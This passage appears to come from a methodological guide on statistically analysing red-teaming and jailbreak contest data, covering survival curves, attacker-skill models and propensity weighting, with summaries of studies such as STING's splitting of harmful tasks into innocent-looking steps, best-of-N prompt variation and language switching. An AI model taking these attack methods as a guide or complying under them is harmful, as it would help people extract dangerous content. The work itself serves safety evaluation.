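The shortcut fails when attackers quit at different points. For Larch, counting every failure as 30 attempts gives a mean of 24.1 instead of 22.9, because this treats the early quitters as if they would have kept failing. Counting only the attempts they made treats them as if they had succeeded when they quit, and gives 17.3.

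These errors can make equally robust models look very different. Suppose each attempt on either of two models succeeds with probability 0.05, but attackers make up to 30 attempts on one model and give up after 10 on the other.

| Mean attempts | Attackers persist for 30 | Attackers give up after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures counted as 30 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Failures counted as attempts made | 15.7 | 8.0 |
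| Restricted mean, limit 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Only the last row compares the models on equal terms. The Kaplan-Meier method can't recover a restricted mean with a limit of 30 for the second model either, since nobody attacked that model for that long. The limit has to stay within the range where both models have data.

Unequal persistence also affected the experiment by Guo and colleagues, where paid workers probably kept trying longer on the hardened model than on the original. If they had given up on the hardened model as soon as they did on the original, their success rate per task on it would presumably have been even lower.

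Another way to avoid censoring is to keep attacking until an attack succeeds. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings that varied how much computation it used to answer. They continued until they had 20 working prompts for each setting, and the researchers compared the average number of attempts per success. The setting with the most computation took the most attempts. But when the researchers reused prompts that had worked at other settings, the three settings with the most computation were about equally vulnerable, so time to first break doesn't measure resistance to known attacks.

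The UK's AI Security Institute measured effort in expert time. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert about 40 times as much effort on one of two models released six months apart as on the other. If each figure comes from a single search with a constant hazard, two equally robust models would differ by at least this much in the same direction about once in 41 comparisons. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,600.

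### Why the hazard falls

Model B's hazard fell from 5.0% to 1.4% in three attempts, although no behaviour became harder to elicit. The easy behaviours broke first, which left the impossible ones. Statisticians call hidden differences of this kind frailty, because in medical data the frailest patients die first and the survivors are hardier than average.

If each pairing has its own constant chance of success p, the pooled hazard at attempt k is the average of p among the pairings that are still unbroken:

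h(k) = E[p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹] ÷ E[(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹]

When p follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, as Feng and colleagues assume for automated attacks, this simplifies to

h(k) = a ÷ (a + b + k − 1)

With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the hazard is 5% on the first attempt, 1.7% on the 21st and 0.45% on the 101st. It falls even though attackers do not run out of ideas and the model does not become more careful, though someone reading the log might conclude either.

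*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that one automated attack, which improved its prompts in steps, had over half of its successes at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5, and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). The study concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns. Frailty could also explain this result. If the easy targets broke at the first step, the average success rate could fall at later steps even if no particular target became harder to break.

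Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to conversations in which users pressed a model up to eight times to abandon a correct answer. The data covered nine models and 36,951 turns. A sudden change of subject between prompts raised the hazard of a wrong answer, but a larger cumulative change lowered it, and they suggest that the models adapt. Frailty could also explain this, because the model's answer was probably secure from the start in conversations that survived several sudden changes. Important variables also violated the proportional hazards assumption. Survival models that stretch or shrink the time to failure, instead of multiplying the hazard, had about half the prediction error of the Cox models.

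Frailty can also hide differences between models. Suppose that one model has half the hazard of another in every pairing, and that hazards vary between pairings according to a gamma distribution with shape 0.5. If the weaker model's average hazard starts at 10% per attempt, the pooled hazard ratio is 0.5 at first, 0.83 after 20 attempts and 0.95 after 100. Attackers break the weaker model's easy pairings sooner, so its remaining pairings become harder to break relative to the stronger model's. A contest whose attackers make many attempts would therefore understate the stronger model's advantage.

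Stratifying by behaviour removes the part of this distortion that comes from differences between behaviours. To account for differences between attackers, the analyst can multiply each attacker's hazard by a frailty term, which is closely related to a skill score. Estimating these terms well requires several records per attacker. With only one first-break time per attacker, the analyst can't tell whether an attacker's own chances were falling, because a mixture of constant hazards can produce the same survival curve as declining hazards.

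### Predicting beyond the observed budget

Extending a survival curve to budgets that nobody tried is unreliable. Larch had three breaks in 173 attempts. If that hazard stayed constant, attackers would break Larch in 83% of pairings by attempt 100. If attackers who hadn't succeeded by attempt 30 could never succeed, the figure would remain at 38%. The log fits both assumptions reasonably well.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested such predictions using automated "best-of-N" attacks on two small Qwen models. In these attacks, a program tries N random variations of a refused request and succeeds if any of them works. Biroli fitted several formulas to results for up to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests, then compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000 variations per request.

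Earlier studies often described such results with a power law, in which the share of requests still unbroken falls in proportion to N^−ν for some fixed exponent ν. Biroli found that the exponent rises with N. On the larger model, it was 0.33 at 30 variations and 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many variations would cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 2 with an exponent of 0.33, and by a factor of almost 8 with an exponent of 0.89. A power law fitted to the first hundred variations therefore overestimates how many requests remain unbroken, which makes the model look safer than it is.

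The Beta method of Feng and colleagues typically mispredicted the unbroken share by a factor of 1.6 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Biroli's own formula, which has five parameters and assumes that the logarithms of the requests' success rates are roughly normally distributed, was typically off by a factor of 1.2 on both. When Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half, its typical error on the smaller model rose to almost a factor of three.

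That error was so large because the end of the curve depends on very few requests. Once the easier ones have broken, the curve follows the hardest one. On the smaller model, this happened after about 110 variations. A contest with 40 behaviours has far fewer hard cases than a set of 400 requests, so the end of its curve would be even less reliable.

The judge's mistakes matter most on the hardest requests. For the 20 hardest, Biroli checked 97 responses that one automated judge had flagged and another had not. Only two were harmful, so the end of the first judge's curve mostly measured how often that judge was wrong. With the second judge, five of the 400 requests never broke in 10,000 variations.

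Biroli kept unbroken requests in the analysis as censored records. For a Llama model, an alternative method that dropped requests with fewer than three breaks raised the estimated typical success rate per variation from about 6% to 13%. An analyst who studies only the behaviours that somebody managed to elicit would overestimate success rates in the same way.

None of the formulas describes attackers who learn from their failures, and Biroli says the theory doesn't cover attacks that refine their prompts. For human contests, then, the curve should stop while a reasonable number of attackers are still trying. Davidov and colleagues are similarly cautious about single prompts. They calculate a number of responses that a new prompt should survive with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than predicting when an unsafe response will appear.

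### A survival analysis of five models

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete survival analysis of attacks on AI agents described here so far. Its automated attacker, STING, splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and tries to get the model to complete them over a conversation. One judge checks whether the model refused, and another checks whether it completed the current step. An attack counts as a break only if the model completes every step.

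The experiment covered 44 harmful behaviours in four wordings each, for a total of 176 prompt instances. STING tried up to ten strategies on each instance, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first break. Time to first break is measured in strategies, so a strategy that fails in two turns counts the same as one that takes all ten.

STING keeps attacking each unbroken instance through the tenth strategy, so censoring occurs only at that point. The Kaplan-Meier estimate therefore equals the share of instances broken so far. STING also doesn't choose its targets, which removes most of the selection found in contests. However, the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the Greenwood formula treats the 176 instances as independent even though they come from 44 behaviours.

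Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve with a measure they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD:

RMJD(10) = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(10)

RMJD is the average number of points per instance. An instance scores ten points if it breaks on the first strategy, one if it breaks on the tenth, and none if it never breaks, so a higher RMJD means a weaker model. If half of the instances broke on the first strategy and the rest never broke, RMJD would be 5. If the same half broke on the tenth strategy instead, RMJD would be 0.5, although the success rate would be 50% in both cases.

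The table lists the five models from weakest to strongest by RMJD, with their results in English. The harm score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the harmful task the model completed.

| Model | Instances broken within 10 strategies | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 32.3 |

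The models ranked in the same order at different numbers of strategies. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are too close on the harm score to separate, but Claude broke much less often. Qwen3-Next ranked last, but its position is somewhat uncertain because the same model was also the attacker and both judges. Human reviewers found few errors in samples of the judges' decisions, which makes a large bias less likely.

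Talokar and colleagues also attacked three of the models in six other languages. They used a Cox model stratified by harmful task to compare each language with English. A hazard ratio above 1 means that the model was easier to break in that language. These are the 95% intervals:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
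| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu. Models were not consistently easier to break in languages with little training data, although earlier studies of chatbots had found that they were.

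Qwen3-Next's result in Telugu probably doesn't show better safety. Talokar and colleagues found that the model often went along with the harmful task but used its tools badly, so the judge didn't count a break. The model's harm score was slightly higher in Telugu than in English. The hazard ratio of around 0.57 also makes the difference look bigger than the final success rates of 80% and 85% do. Frailty would produce this mismatch, since the Cox model compares languages within each task, while the success rates pool easy and hard tasks.

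When they counted an instance as broken if any of the seven languages worked, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 44% to 77%. They take this as evidence that attackers gain from switching languages. But seven languages allow up to 70 tries instead of ten, and trying 60 more strategies in English would probably have produced some of the increase.

Even with equal budgets, the hazard depends on who is attacking. Talokar and colleagues replaced STING's attacker, its judges and the model that devised its strategies, using a weaker model for the strategies. Qwen3-Next's average harm score fell from 69.7 to 58.8. Replacing only the attacker and judges had hardly any effect, so most of the drop came from worse strategies.

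## Separating attacker skill from model robustness

A survival curve depends on both the AI model and the people who attacked it, so skilled attackers can make a robust model look weak. Skill models are meant to separate these effects by giving every attacker and every AI model a score. They rely on attackers who tried several AI models to distinguish successes due to the attacker's skill from those due to the target's weakness.

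### Skill minus robustness

Let p be the chance that attacker i breaks model j on behaviour b in a single attempt. The simplest skill model is

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = sᵢ − rⱼ − d_b

where sᵢ is the attacker's skill, rⱼ the model's robustness and d_b the difficulty of the behaviour. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a break. One extra unit of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every target.

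Suppose an expert has a skill of +1 and a novice has a skill of −1. Two models, Cedar and Beech, have robustness 3.0 and 2.5, and the behaviour has difficulty zero. The expert's log-odds of success against Cedar are 1 − 3 = −2, which is a probability of 11.9%.

| | Cedar (3.0) | Beech (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (+1) | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Novice (−1) | 1.8% | 2.9% |

If experts make 90% of the attempts on Cedar and 10% of those on Beech, the raw ASRs are 10.9% and 4.5%, so Beech looks more robust even though Cedar is. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. A model of attacker skill can correct the ranking if enough attackers, expert or not, tried both Cedar and Beech.

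To see why, take people who made one attempt on each model and broke exactly one. Among experts, the odds that the broken model was Beech are (0.182 × 0.881) ÷ (0.119 × 0.818), or 1.65. Among novices they are also 1.65. In both groups the odds equal e^(3.0 − 2.5), which depends only on the difference in robustness. Skill cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know who the experts are.

This cancellation is the main attraction of the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for school tests. In the model, a pupil's ability minus a question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. It is the simplest member of a family called item response theory. The two-parameter version that Kang uses also multiplies the difference by a number specific to each question. In a contest, a high multiplier would mean that experts do far better than novices on a behaviour, and a multiplier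 near zero would mean that skill hardly matters.

The Bradley-Terry model applies the same equation to games between two players, and Elo ratings in chess are closely related. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual formula for converting scores to Elo ratings on AI leaderboards, 1500 + (400 ÷ ln 10) × score. One unit of log-odds is worth about 174 Elo points, so Cedar leads Beech by 87 points.

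Differences between attackers can be nearly as large as differences between targets. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a competition in which participants submitted programs that attacked or defended one fixed model. Success rates varied by 23.3 percentage points across attacking programs and by 26.5 across defending programs.

Some researchers measure skill outside the contest instead. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts how often one AI model breaks another from the gap between their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. General ability may be a workable measure of the attacker's skill, but it is a doubtful measure of the target's robustness. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31, not statistically significant) between a model's score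 on a difficult science test and its ASR.

### RedTeam Arena's extended Elo

In 2024, LMSYS, the research group known for its chatbot leaderboard, launched a public game in which players tried to make a model say a target "bad word". *RedTeam Arena* explains how the group scored players, models and prompts together. It treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and prompt.

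Each round becomes three lists of zeros and a single 1, which marks the player, the model or the prompt involved. The probability that the player wins is

e^player ÷ (e^player + e^(model + prompt))

This is the skill equation above, with the prompt in place of the behaviour. LMSYS calls it "Extended Elo".

The site updated the scores after each round by taking a small step that would have made the observed result more likely. The player's score changes by

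η × (outcome − predicted probability)

where the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η sets the step size. The model's and prompt's scores move by the same amount in the opposite direction. With η = 0.1, an expert who breaks Cedar gains 0.088, while one who fails loses only 0.012, because failure was the likelier result. Without the prompt score, this is the ordinary Elo update.

LMSYS claims that the extended version of Elo needs less data. Ordinary Elo could treat each model-prompt pair as a separate opponent, but 20 models and 100 prompts would require 2,000 scores, compared with 120 in the extended version. Doubling both numbers quadruples the pairs but only doubles the separate scores, which is why LMSYS describes the saving in sample size as quadratic. This argument counts scores and assumes that the equation is right. If some prompts are hard on one model and easy on another,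 120 scores can't describe the results, however many rounds people play.

Forfeits are a bigger problem because the post defines the outcome as 1 "if the player won (or forfeited)", so giving up counts as beating the model. Suppose that average players win 10 rounds out of 100 against some model, lose 60 and forfeit 30. The model would appear to lose 40% of its rounds instead of 10%, which lowers its robustness score by about 1.8. A player could also climb the leaderboard by forfeiting every round, so the mistake may be in the post rather than the software. LMArena, which grew out of the LMSYS leaderboard, repeats the definition in its later version of the post (*An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*) and still promises a fuller write-up. Counting a forfeit as a loss for the player wouldn't be quite right either, because a forfeit is a censored record and the player might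 have won by continuing.

Updating scores after every round suits a live leaderboard, but the final scores depend on the order of play. For this reason, *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, fits a Bradley-Terry model to all its comparisons at once. An analyst with a finished contest log can do the same. Neither approach corrects for reused attacks. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to redundant data, so reused attacks distort skill scores as well as ASRs.

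Unlike most contests, RedTeam Arena sampled the model and the prompt for each round, so strong players couldn't choose to gather on one model. This is a big advantage, because when players choose their own models, the ranking relies much more on the skill scores to correct for differences in attacker skill.

### Attackers who link the models

The skill equation depends only on the difference between attacker skill and model robustness, so adding 1 to every skill and every robustness score changes no prediction. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by fixing the average skill at zero.

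A more serious problem arises when a contest splits into groups that share no attackers or models. If one group attacks only Cedar and another attacks only Beech, the analyst can add 1 to Cedar's robustness and to the skill of everyone who attacked it without changing any predicted success rate. Cedar's robustness relative to Beech is therefore arbitrary. If attacks succeed 11% of the time against Cedar and 4% against Beech, Cedar could be weaker or its attackers could be better, and more attacks by each group on the same model would not settle which.

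People who attack both models make it possible to separate model robustness from attacker skill. If some people attack Cedar and Oak and others attack Oak and Beech, Cedar and Beech can be compared indirectly through Oak, although every extra step adds uncertainty. If only five people attacked both models, a thousand others who each attacked only one add very little to the comparison.

The invented log at the start has this weakness, since only Ana's three attempts are useful for comparing Fir and Oak. Ben never broke Oak, and a low enough skill score would explain his failures however weak Oak was. Only Cleo tried the insulin behaviour, so we can't separate her skill from the behaviour's difficulty.

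Real contests can be much better connected. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, most of the 13 models had 130 to 160 attackers each. If the rest had similar numbers, the 464 participants tried about four models each on average. Before fitting anything, an organiser should count how many people attacked both models in each pair, and how many of those people had at least one break and one failure.

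Statistically adjusting for a model's small number of battles doesn't link it to other models. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind its current leaderboards, reweights the data so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly. This may help a model that joined late, but if none of its attackers attacked any other model, its position relative to the others is still unknown.

### People with few attempts

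If analysts estimate each person's skill from that person's attempts alone, someone who breaks a model on their only attempt gets an estimate of infinity, and someone who fails twice and leaves gets minus infinity. To avoid this, analysts treat skills as random effects, which means assuming that they come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimating its spread from the data. This moves each person's estimate towards the average, especially for people with the least data, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

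The table shows what happens if skills have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each person attacked only Cedar, on a behaviour of difficulty 0.

| Record against Cedar | Skill without shrinkage | Skill with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 break in 1 attempt | Infinite | 0.89 |
| 0 breaks in 2 attempts | Minus infinity | −0.09 |
| 0 breaks in 100 attempts | Minus infinity | −1.32 |
| 30 breaks in 100 attempts | 2.15 | 2.05 |

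Two failures against a robust model barely lower the estimate of an attacker's skill, because almost anyone would fail twice, but a hundred failures lower it a lot.

The amount of shrinkage matters. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores when fitting its Bradley-Terry model. This is equivalent to a normal prior on the scores with a standard deviation of about 7, which keeps them finite but otherwise hardly shrinks them.

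Random effects can also bring back the bias that the skill scores were supposed to remove. They assume that a person's skill is unrelated to which models the person attacks, which is false if experts gather on Cedar. This assumption has little effect when each person makes many attempts, but with few attempts the skill model shrinks the estimated skill of Cedar's experts towards the average and attributes some of their success to Cedar being weak. If everyone makes a single attempt, the skill model ranks the AI models in the same order as raw ASR. The skill model also places two unlinked groups on one scale without warning, by assuming that both groups are equally skilled on average.

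For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected attacks from 324 crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were clearly better than others at getting harmful responses, but those who made more attacks weren't necessarily more skilled. Some used the same template repeatedly, probably because Anthropic paid them per set of conversations.

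Ganguli and colleagues checked whether this affected the comparison between models by fitting a regression with a random effect for each worker. The regression also adjusted for how harmful the worker's stated aim was and which of two hiring platforms the worker came from. Their main conclusions held, which is reassuring for that dataset. But they had assigned workers to models at random, so differences in skill were unlikely to bias the comparison much even without the regression. The result doesn't show that the same regression would work where attackers choose which model to attack.

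The normal distribution is a further assumption. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyse a ten-day contest with 11 challenges that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 217 active teams, 124 solved at least ten challenges. All of those attempted the final challenge, and 73 solved it. Among the other 93 teams, 46 attempted it and only one succeeded. (Solving the final challenge counts towards the ten, but only one team would have dropped below ten without it.)

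The gap between the two groups is about 4.2 units of log-odds, more than twice the gap between the expert and the novice above, although this one is for solving a challenge eventually rather than on a single attempt. Bozdemir and colleagues describe the distribution of skill as having two peaks. If they are right, a normal distribution would pull estimates of newcomers' skill towards a middle where there are few people, and a mixture of two distributions would fit better. But 72 teams solved everything, so the upper peak may exist partly because the contest had no harder challenges to separate those teams.

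The final challenge also illustrates selection. Its success rate was 74 out of 170, or 44%, among teams that tried it. Half of the weaker teams never tried it, and they would probably have lowered the rate.

### Skill that grows

Attackers improve during a contest, but the equation gives each person a single skill score, which reflects their average skill over the whole contest. If a model is added in the last week, its attackers are by then more skilled than their scores indicate, so the model looks weaker than it is.

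The simplest remedy is to add a term for practice, such as

sᵢ + g × log(1 + earlier attempts by attacker i)

where the data determine g. A separate term for each week can also absorb improvements that everyone shares. Both need some continuity. If people stop attacking the old models as soon as the new one arrives, the analyst can't tell whether attackers got better or the new model is easier.

Skill can also spread from person to person. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), an online game, players wrote defences for their own accounts and attacked other people's. Players could see every attack on their own account, and successful strategies then spread through the game in waves. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) compared attacks that a player had received with attacks that others were sending at the same time but the player never received. Players selectively reused attacks that the game had scored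 as successes, even though many near misses also looked like successes to a human reader.

A player who happens to come across one good trick can improve suddenly, without any practice, and a smooth learning curve would miss that jump. Most contests don't show players each other's attacks, but players may talk to each other, and an attack log doesn't record when someone learns a trick in, say, a chat room.

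Some of what an attacker learns applies only to the current target. Jain and colleagues gave AI attackers up to 15 attempts per battle in three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none of 36. The attackers were equally able, so the difference came from what they learned about the target during the battle. If an analyst counted this learning as general skill, the equation would overestimate the same attacker's success against another model.

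### Specialists

The skill equation makes two assumptions that may be false. The first is that an attacker who is better against one model is better against all of them by the same amount. The second is that a more robust model is more robust on every behaviour.

Jain and colleagues in effect tested both assumptions by having three AI models attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. Each cell below shows the share of 105 battles that the attacker won.

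| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Opus was the best attacker against two of the targets, but Gemini did slightly better than Opus against itself. Gemini was less than half as successful as Opus against the other two targets, which suggests that it is somewhat specialized in exploiting its own weaknesses. The evidence is weak, because Gemini's lead over Opus when attacking itself was only two battles.

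The differences between behaviours are much clearer. In one scenario, a coding assistant has to protect a previous user's secret. In another, an assistant that helps to decide which papers to publish has to resist a false claim of authority in an author's reply. A follow-up with 60 battles per target gave these results:

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
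| Reveal the secret | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Accept the paper | 0.0% | 1.7% | 43.3% |

Gemini is almost three log-odds units more robust than Opus on the first behaviour but far less robust on the second. A single robustness score for each model would average these differences together, so the ranking would depend on how many behaviours of each type the organiser included. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for the follow-up because the first results showed large gaps, so they are not typical, but the contrast remained in the larger sample.

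An analyst can allow for such patterns by adding interaction terms:

log-odds of a break = sᵢ − rⱼ − d_b + uᵢⱼ + vⱼ_b

Here uᵢⱼ is the extra success that attacker i has against model j, and vⱼ_b is model j's extra weakness on behaviour b. Most of these pairs have little data, so their terms also need to be random effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies this approach to ordinary agent tests, using 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent). Its terms for how well a model suits a particular scaffold or benchmark can change the ranking even when the models' average scores stay the same.

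Interactions between attacker and model also make people who attacked both models less useful for comparing them. Someone's results against Cedar and Beech show which is more robust only if that person isn't a specialist in one of them. In a free-choice contest, specialists probably spend most of their time on the model they are good at breaking, so it looks weaker than it would against attackers assigned at random. This bias would average out if many people attacked both models for reasons unrelated to their strengths, but not if only a few people did and they switched back to a favourite target.

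### A simulation that favours the method

Kang also tested whether an item response model could correct the rankings that averaging had distorted. For the imaginary security products, averaging had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, while the item response model recovered the exact order from the same results. It used other products' results to estimate which kinds of attack were harder, and gave credit to products that had faced mostly hard ones.

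Kang then ran 150 combinations of missing data and unequal difficulty, each with ten systems, ten tests and 100 trials for every system-test pair that wasn't missing. In the worst case, 70% of the pairs were missing in a way that depended on difficulty, and the average correlation with the true order was 0.24 for simple averages. When pairs were missing at random, that correlation never fell below 0.77. For the item response model, it was at least 0.993 in all 150 combinations.

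These numbers are close to a best case for the method, because Kang fitted the same two-parameter equation that generated the data. Kang acknowledges that the design "intentionally favors" methods that can model difficulty. The simulation shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold in a contest.

The simulated systems also faced fixed tests rather than human attackers. The same arithmetic applies if each attacker is treated as a test that a model passes by resisting, but attackers can learn, specialise or give up. The simulated tests had plenty of data, whereas many contest participants make only a few attempts. Kang required every system to face at least two tests, and every test to cover at least three systems. Much of a contest log might fail the second requirement, which excludes people who attacked only one or two models. A harder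 trial would simulate specialists and late learners, fit the same simple equation and measure how much of the correct ranking it still recovers.

### From scores back to success rates

A robustness score of 3.0 means little to someone choosing a model. To turn it back into a success rate, the analyst names a reference population of attackers and a list of behaviours, predicts the chance of a break for each combination, and averages:

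ASRⱼ = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − rⱼ − d_b))

The population has to be the same for every model. For Cedar and Beech, three choices give:

| Reference population | Cedar | Beech |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Half experts, half novices | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| One expert for every nine novices | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Cedar ranks higher every time, because without interactions the more robust model is harder for every attacker to break, but its lead varies from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. With interactions, the order can also change. In the terms of *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the reference population is part of the threat model that defines the estimand, so the organiser should state it with the ranking.

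Cedar's rate in the half-and-half population is 6.9%. Calculating the rate for an attacker of average skill, which is zero in this population, gives 4.7%. That figure is too low because the experts raise the average rate by more than the novices lower it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) also uses predictions to compare instructions for red teamers, with a mixed model of 20,812 attacks that includes random effects for the target model, the type of risk and the source template.

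The same method gives the chance of a break within a given number of attempts. If attempts are independent and skills stay constant, an expert has a 72% chance of breaking Cedar within ten attempts and a novice 17%, so the average for the half-and-half population is 44%, compared with 56% for Beech. Applying Cedar's average per-attempt rate of 6.9% to ten attempts would give 51%, which is too high because it ignores the differences in skill.

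The organiser also has to decide whether to average over people or over attempts. In Ganguli's data, the 50 most prolific workers would carry about 80% of the weight if every attack counted equally, but about 15% if every worker did. Averaging over attempts describes the attacks made in that contest, while averaging over people describes the result to expect from a randomly chosen participant. If many people made few attempts, averaging their shrunken skill scores would make the population look more uniform than it is, so it's better to draw skills from the fitted distribution.

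## Weighting for target choice and for giving up

A skill model predicts how often each attacker would succeed. Weighting instead predicts which AI model each attacker would choose, and counts an attempt more heavily if it came from the kind of person who rarely attacked that model. The method is common in medical research. Doctors often give a drug to their sickest patients, so it can appear to kill people even when it helps them. Similarly, attackers in a contest choose their own targets, so an AI model can appear weak because it attracted skilled attackers.

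### The attacked model as a treatment

*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) starts from the idea that every patient has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. Researchers see only one of them, so estimating a treatment's effect is partly a missing-data problem. Similarly, Ben's first attempt on Oak failed, but we don't know whether it would have succeeded on Fir. If we knew both outcomes for every attempt, we could rank the two models by counting the successful attacks on each.

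The propensity score is the chance that someone receives the treatment, given what the researcher knew about them beforehand:

e(x) = P(attacks model A | recorded characteristics x)

Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that this number can replace the whole list of characteristics. An experienced attacker who joined late and a beginner who joined early may both have a 70% chance of choosing A. Among people with the same chance, those who attacked A and those who attacked B have the same mix of experience and joining dates on average, so it's fair to compare their results.

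Weighting for target choice requires three assumptions. The log must record everything that affects both the choice of model and the chance of success. Every kind of attacker must have some chance of attacking every model (overlap). One attempt must not change the outcome of another.

### Testing the assumptions on a real contest

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena came close to meeting the first assumption when each participant arrived, because the model names were invented and the starting model was effectively random. If everyone had accepted the default, about 36 people would have started on each of the 13 models. But participants could switch after seeing a few replies. Skilled attackers might then have looked for harder models and beginners for easier ones, and the log does not record skill.

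No amount of data can rule out an unrecorded cause. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, say that researchers can only hope the remaining bias is small. An analyst can at least check whether earlier success predicts which model people attack next. If it does, aspects of skill that the log doesn't record probably affect the choice too.

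Overlap failed in parts of the Arena. Nobody could attack GPT-5.1 in the first main wave, or three text-only models on the eight behaviours that needed images. Weights can't repair this, because there are no attempts to weight. In an invented study by Robins and colleagues, treatment lowers a risk by 32 percentage points. When they removed all treated patients from one group, weighting still produced an estimate, but it was 24 points. The safest remedy is to compare GPT-5.1 with other models only on second-wave attempts, and the text-only models only on the 29 behaviours that attackers could try on every model.

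The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that it fails when, for example, people compete for resources. In a contest, it fails because attackers reuse attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that breaks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time attackers discovered templates that worked on many models. One family of 19 similar attacks came from nine people, who may have shared it or all known the same older technique.

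Each participant saw different names for the models, so telling others that "Capella" was easy didn't help them. Participants could still share the text of an attack. If sharing was common, a model's break rate depended partly on how many people had already broken the other models. A weighted rate then describes the model in a contest with roughly that amount of sharing, and might not apply if everybody had attacked the same model from the start.

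An analyst can reduce the problem by counting only first breaks and recording whether an attack resembles one that worked earlier. These steps work better when attackers reuse their own attacks than when they act on tips, because tips usually leave no trace in the log.

### Weighting the expert and novice log

Let M be the model that someone attacked, Y equal 1 for a break and 0 otherwise, and Y(m) be the outcome if the same attempt had been on model m. Let e_m(x) be the chance that an attempt with characteristics x is on model m. Inverse-probability weighting divides each attempt by the chance of the choice that the attacker made:

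weighted rate for m = Σ Y ÷ e_m(x), divided by Σ 1 ÷ e_m(x)

Both sums run over the attempts on model m. To see why this works, take all attempts with the same x. Only a share e_m(x) of them were on model m, so dividing by e_m(x) restores the full number. In symbols,

E[1(M = m) × Y ÷ e_m(x)] = E[e_m(x) × P(Y(m) = 1 | x) ÷ e_m(x)] = P(Y(m) = 1)

where 1(M = m) is 1 for attempts on model m and 0 for the rest. The first step assumes that, given x, the choice of model is unrelated to how the attempt would have gone. The division also requires e_m(x) to be above zero, which is the overlap condition.

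In the earlier log where experts gathered on model A, experts chose A with probability 0.9 and novices chose it with probability 0.1. The common choices therefore get a weight of 1.11 and the rare ones a weight of 10.

| | Attempts | Breaks | Weight | Weighted attempts | Weighted breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on A | 900 | 90 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Novices on A | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
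| Experts on B | 100 | 15 | 10 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Novices on B | 900 | 18 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 20 |

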